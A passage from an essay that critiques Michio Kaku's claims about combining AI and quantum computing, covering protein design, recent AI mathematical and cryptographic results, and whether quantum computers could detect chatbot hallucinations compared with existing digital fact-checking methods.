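Kaku uses proteins to show how the merger would work, but his account is not quite consistent. In *End of the Age of Silicon* he writes that precisely how a protein folds is "beyond the capability of any conventional computer". On the next page he praises AlphaFold, which runs on conventional computers. One can reconcile the two statements, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, not how it folds into it. But digital computers can also simulate the folding, at least for small proteins. In 2011 the company D. E. Shaw Research did this for 12 of them on a purpose-built digital supercomputer.

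DeepMind trained its AlphaFold program on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. The program learned how the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein relates to its finished shape, and did not have to calculate the behavior of each electron. By July 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

According to *AI and Quantum Computers*, Kaku regards this as the easy part. In his view, finding out what a protein does and designing new ones to order would take a full quantum simulation without approximations, which only a quantum computer could run. Protein design has turned out not to need such a simulation. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion, a neural network trained to restore known protein structures that researchers had scrambled. Starting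 from noise, it produces the outline of a new protein. A second network chooses amino acids to fit the outline, and AlphaFold can then check whether the chain should fold as intended. Biologists make the most promising candidates and test them in the laboratory.

Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025), in *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, used this approach to make proteins that protected mice from otherwise lethal doses of cobra toxins. Lauko and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, designed working enzymes shaped unlike their natural counterparts. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, so this is design for function in the sense Kaku had in mind, and neither group used a quantum computer.

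Some problems remain unsolved, including Kaku's favorite example, modeling the enzyme that bacteria use to make fertilizer. In the Google talk, he said there was "no way" a digital computer could model it. The reaction takes place at a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms called FeMoco, whose electrons influence one another so strongly that the usual digital approximations become unreliable. *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, a December 2025 essay from Quantum Frontiers, lists FeMoco among the unsolved problems of quantum chemistry.

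The essay proposes a different way from Kaku's to combine AI and quantum computing. AlphaFold succeeded because it had plenty of experimental data to learn from, but chemists have no comparable data for molecules like FeMoco. A quantum computer could calculate enough examples to train a digital AI, which would then make predictions without it. AI might therefore need quantum computers only temporarily, to supply training data.

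AI would have a lasting need for quantum computers if nature contained some quantity that quantum computers can calculate and check but digital computers cannot predict in typical cases, even after training. According to Quantum Frontiers, Google has produced a signal of this kind in an artificial system of qubits. It is not yet known whether chemistry contains any such quantities, and Kaku's case for a permanent partnership depends heavily on the answer.

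### What AI has done on digital hardware

Kaku's remaining complaint is that chatbots are not original. He told CNN that a chatbot "simply rearranges whatever is on the internet already" (quoted in Hetzner). Chatbots do learn from human writing and sometimes reproduce passages of it, but training adjusts the settings of a neural network rather than storing a library of snippets. A good way to test Kaku's claim is to give AI a problem that nobody has solved, because the internet then has no answer to rearrange.

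In 2026, AI systems running on digital computers solved several such problems, including the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports a dispute over the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents relied more on other people's ideas than OpenAI acknowledges, but they still could not have copied those ideas from the web.

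The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October, is harder to describe as rearrangement. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. The theorem also bears on Kaku's hopes for optimization. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), writing in Daedalus, argue that digital AI struggles with hard optimization problems, where the best solution is hidden among a vast number of candidates, and that quantum computers could find better solutions in the same time. The theorem implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so quantum computers probably can't do it either. But the theorem concerns the worst cases, so quantum computers might still do better on problems with helpful structure.

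An attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, is more awkward for Kaku. He presents code-breaking as a prime example of what quantum computers can do, but this attack was found with AI running on a digital computer. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). Nobody had yet put HAWK into use, so the attack exposed no one's messages.

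Kaku's complaint has some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work as a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. This is a milder version of what Kaku told CNN, and it shows that solving a famous problem does not make a model a good all-round researcher. It is hard to see how a quantum computer would help. More computing power might let a model make more attempts, but someone would still have to choose the best one, and Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

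## Could a quantum computer check what a chatbot says?

A chatbot writes its true and false statements in the same way, by predicting likely text, so a reader often cannot tell them apart. When a chatbot presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. In early May 2023, on episode 1980 of Joe Rogan's podcast, Kaku proposed that quantum computers could check what chatbots write.

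### The exchange with Rogan

OGJRE's *Michio Kaku on Quantum Computing and AI Chat-bots* includes a machine-made transcript that does not label the speakers. Readers can mostly tell who is speaking, and SlashGear's *Physicist Dr. Michio Kaku Says This Technology Will Revolutionize AI Chat-Bots* attributes several lines by name.

Rogan asked what would happen if quantum computing "gets involved in AI". Kaku replied that chatbots were a revolution in software and quantum computers a revolution in hardware, and "when they get together, watch out". He said that a high school student might post science fiction on the web, and a chatbot could work pieces of it into an essay because it does not know what is correct. Kaku's publisher has a fact checker who goes through the statements in his books, though those checks did not catch his mistakes about factoring and memory. But "there is no fact checker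 for chatbots", he said, and "quantum computers can act as a fact checker". Someone could ask one to remove "all the garbage" from an article, "and it'll do that".

Rogan immediately objected, asking who would be "the arbiter of the information" and whether a chatbot might be ideologically biased. Kaku answered that a chatbot decides nothing and only splices text together, but he did not say who would decide for the quantum computer. Rogan then seems to have suggested that a quantum machine might recognize partial truths. Kaku said it could rate one statement "90% correct", another "totally wrong" and a third "sometimes correct". He did not explain how the machine would arrive at 90 percent.

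A little later, one of them, almost certainly Rogan, asked who would control such a machine if China built it first. SlashGear credits Kaku with this worry, but the question interrupts Kaku's point about automatic checking, and the reply begins "Well, we have to make sure". Kaku answered that American quantum computers should check other people's to make sure that they were not "fudging the facts". But Rogan's question about control applies to the American computers too. If an American and a Chinese computer disagreed about who had started a war, someone would still need evidence about the war to tell which was right.

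Kaku worried that politicians would step in if the industry did not check facts itself. He also said that correct ideas emerge from a struggle with incorrect ones, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that deletes the incorrect ones.

Three months later, Kaku told CNN that the difference between true and false "has to be put in by a human". The two statements are compatible if people supply the facts and a quantum computer compares the chatbot's text with them. But then people would do the part that chatbots cannot, and the quantum computer would add only speed, which is much less than he had promised Rogan.

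### A false birth date

Suppose a chatbot says that Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1816, when the correct year is 1815. A programmer could put all 36,500 or so dates of the nineteenth century into superposition, and Grover's algorithm would find the right one in about 150 steps. But every step runs a procedure that checks for the right date, so the programmer must give the computer a reliable record of Lovelace's birth. Anyone who has that record can read the date from it. Without the record, the algorithm can't determine which amplitude to increase.

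The record may exist somewhere in an enormous archive. Scientific American illustrates quantum search with an unordered phone book. With a billion entries, Grover's algorithm would need about 25,000 steps instead of 500 million attempts. But archives and search engines keep their entries in order. An ordinary computer can find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion with about 30 comparisons, because each one halves the part left to search. A quantum computer would also have to load the whole archive first, which would cancel the time saved by a faster search.

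Even a short piece of text is too much for today's quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *Study Shows Quantum Computers Can Compare Meaning in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Timo Aukusti Laine of the Financial Physics Lab in Finland. Language models represent a sentence as hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a program can estimate how similar two sentences are by comparing their numbers. Laine did this on a real quantum computer, but compared only one or a few of the numbers at a time, and the method was neither faster nor more accurate than the usual one. Even a perfect version would measure similarity rather than truth, and a sentence that correctly gives 1815 as the year of Lovelace's birth is very similar to one that wrongly gives 1816.

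A theoretical result suggests that detecting a chatbot's false statements depends more on having the right information than on computing speed. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the true statements as a set and any statement outside it as a hallucination. If developers train a detector only on examples of true statements, reliable detection is impossible for most collections of such sets. It becomes possible if experts also supply false statements labeled as false. This limit does not depend on the detector's speed, so it would also apply to a quantum computer. The result supports what Kaku said on CNN better than what he told Rogan.

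Few critics addressed the fact-checker claim. In *Michio Kaku and science popularization in the Age of Shamelessness* (2023), a physicist wrote that Kaku was wrong about "nearly everything" in the interview, but did not single out this claim. The Quantum Insider deliberately left the "more hyped up claims" out of *Michio Kaku Talks with Joe Rogan About the Future of Quantum Computing* (2023). Among the book's reviewers, Sanders came closest when he wrote that ordinary computers already process language efficiently. He also thought ChatGPT would explain the basics of quantum computing at least as accurately as Kaku's book.

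The Brogan Report's *Episode 1980*, an anonymous critique of the podcast, replies directly by quoting a Substack writer who could not see why new hardware would solve a software problem. (It also accuses Rogan of not pushing back, although he asked who would decide what is true.) The writer's objection is sound but incomplete, because better software could not confirm Lovelace's birthday without a record either.

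### Claims a quantum computer could check

Some facts can be calculated from the laws of physics even if nobody has recorded them. Suppose an AI predicts the lowest energy that the electrons in a molecule can have. A quantum computer can prepare a possible state of those electrons and measure its average energy, which can never be below the true minimum. If the result is lower than the AI's prediction, the prediction was too high. If the result is higher, the AI may still be right, because the quantum computer may have prepared a state with more than the minimum energy. The test can therefore rule out some wrong answers, but it cannot confirm that an answer is right.

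Instead of stating an energy, an AI can also propose a quantum circuit for researchers to test. In *An LLM System for Autonomous Variational Quantum Circuit Design* (2026), Sakka, Mizukami and Mitarai had language models design circuits over repeated rounds and tested the designs on seven molecules. The resulting energies were about as accurate as those from widely used designs. A hallucination does little harm in such a system because a flawed design scores poorly when tested.

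A digital computer can check what a chatbot says about the energy of small molecules. For large ones, the quantum computer's own errors become a problem, since a small difference between two energies may be noise and there may be no digital calculation to check it against. Most of what people ask chatbots isn't about the energy of molecules.

### Quantum methods tried on chatbots

The work closest to Kaku's proposal uses quantum mathematics but no quantum computer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes a hallucination detector that ran on a workstation with an ordinary graphics processor. The detector puts the same question to a language model several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. It also treats the probabilities of the answers as if they formed a quantum wave and calculates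 how much a slight disturbance would change them, because unstable probabilities are a warning sign of hallucination.

In one example, the experimenters asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. Across 116 experiments, with eight fairly small models and four sets of questions, the detector generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than existing methods. But because it looks for answers that vary arbitrarily, it could miss an error that a chatbot repeats, such as giving 1816 as the year of Lovelace's birth ten times in a row.

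In *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Flores-Garrigós, Dev and colleagues (2025) used real quantum computers made by IBM. They asked a chatbot the same question many times and broke its reasoning into fragments. The quantum computer then searched for the best combination of fragments to send back to the chatbot for a final answer. On a set of hard reasoning problems, the system scored up to 9 percentage points higher than leading reasoning models of the time.

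The choice of the best combination depended mainly on how often fragments appeared, alone and together, with a penalty for repetition, so a popular falsehood would score well. The task also probably did not need a quantum computer. One example had 33 fragments, which allow about 8.6 billion combinations, few enough for a digital computer to try them all.

In May 2026, Multiverse Computing added a small quantum component to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. According to Live Science's *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*, the company trained the component's roughly 6,000 settings on a digital computer, then ran it on a 156-qubit IBM machine. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell by 1.4 percent. The model also corrected a few answers, including one that had picked Saturn as the only giant planet with rings. Multiverse Computing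 (2026) reports that each answer required thousands of quantum circuits. The component did not give the model a way to look anything up.

*A Quantum Approach to News Verification* (Andronikos and Sirokofskich, 2024) proposes a protocol, designed for news organizations, that is roughly similar to Kaku's idea of quantum computers that check one another. Independent verifiers decide whether a story is true and send their verdicts to news aggregators, along with a proof of honesty based on pairs of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked. The aggregators can compare what they received and identify a verifier who has cheated, but not one who has made an honest mistake.

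Quantum computers might eventually help choose evidence. Some questions can be answered only by combining several documents, but the passages that look most relevant may all repeat the same fact. *QUBO-Optimized Evidence Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering with Unconventional Solvers* (Singh and Vadlamani, 2026) treats the choice of passages as an optimization problem that a quantum computer could work on. The method led to answers about as accurate as those based on passages chosen by a language model. Singh and Vadlamani do not assume that a quantum computer would be faster in general. Their method also needs a separate program to judge how well each passage supports an answer before the optimization starts.

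### How ordinary computers check chatbots

The most common safeguard is to give the chatbot a source to work from, and quantum programmers use it too. *QiboAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for writing quantum computing code. To reduce its hallucinations, the developers collected technical documents, cut them into overlapping pieces and stored a numerical representation of each. When a user asks a question, the program finds the pieces most similar to it and adds them to the chatbot's instructions. Many chatbots do something similar with web pages. For Lovelace, the program would look up a biography and give the model the relevant passage. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this significantly reduces hallucinations in question answering, "as long as a correct reference can be found".

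Other programs look for warning signs in the chatbot itself. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares two approaches. One generates at least five extra answers and looks for disagreement. The other uses a small program called a probe to read the neural network's internal activity, which takes much less computing because it needs only a single pass through the network. *FactCheckmate* (2024) describes a probe trained to predict a hallucination before the model begins its answer. Its training also relied on an outside source of truth, the reference answers used to label earlier answers as right or wrong.

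A program can also check a finished answer against documents. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested SAFE, a system that splits a long answer into factual claims, searches Google for each and uses a language model to assess whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with human checkers 72 percent of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the human checkers right in 19. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's error rate was about 7 percent. SAFE used a language model that is now several generations old, so this figure is only a rough guide to what such systems can do in 2026. But SAFE ran on ordinary computers with access to a search engine, about a year after Kaku told Rogan that chatbots had no fact checker.

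Mathematicians can be far more certain, because a proof is correct if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The proof checker Lean applies those rules on an ordinary computer. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. It doesn't matter how the proof was found, so Lean could check PSI's AI-generated proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture like any other. People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they intended.

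Lean is the sort of checking procedure that Grover's algorithm requires, so a quantum computer might one day use something like it to search for proofs, though with only a square-root speedup. Neither Lean nor a quantum computer could check Lovelace's date of birth, because it does not follow from the axioms of mathematics. Someone would have to enter the date as an assumption, and Lean would accept either 1815 or 1816.
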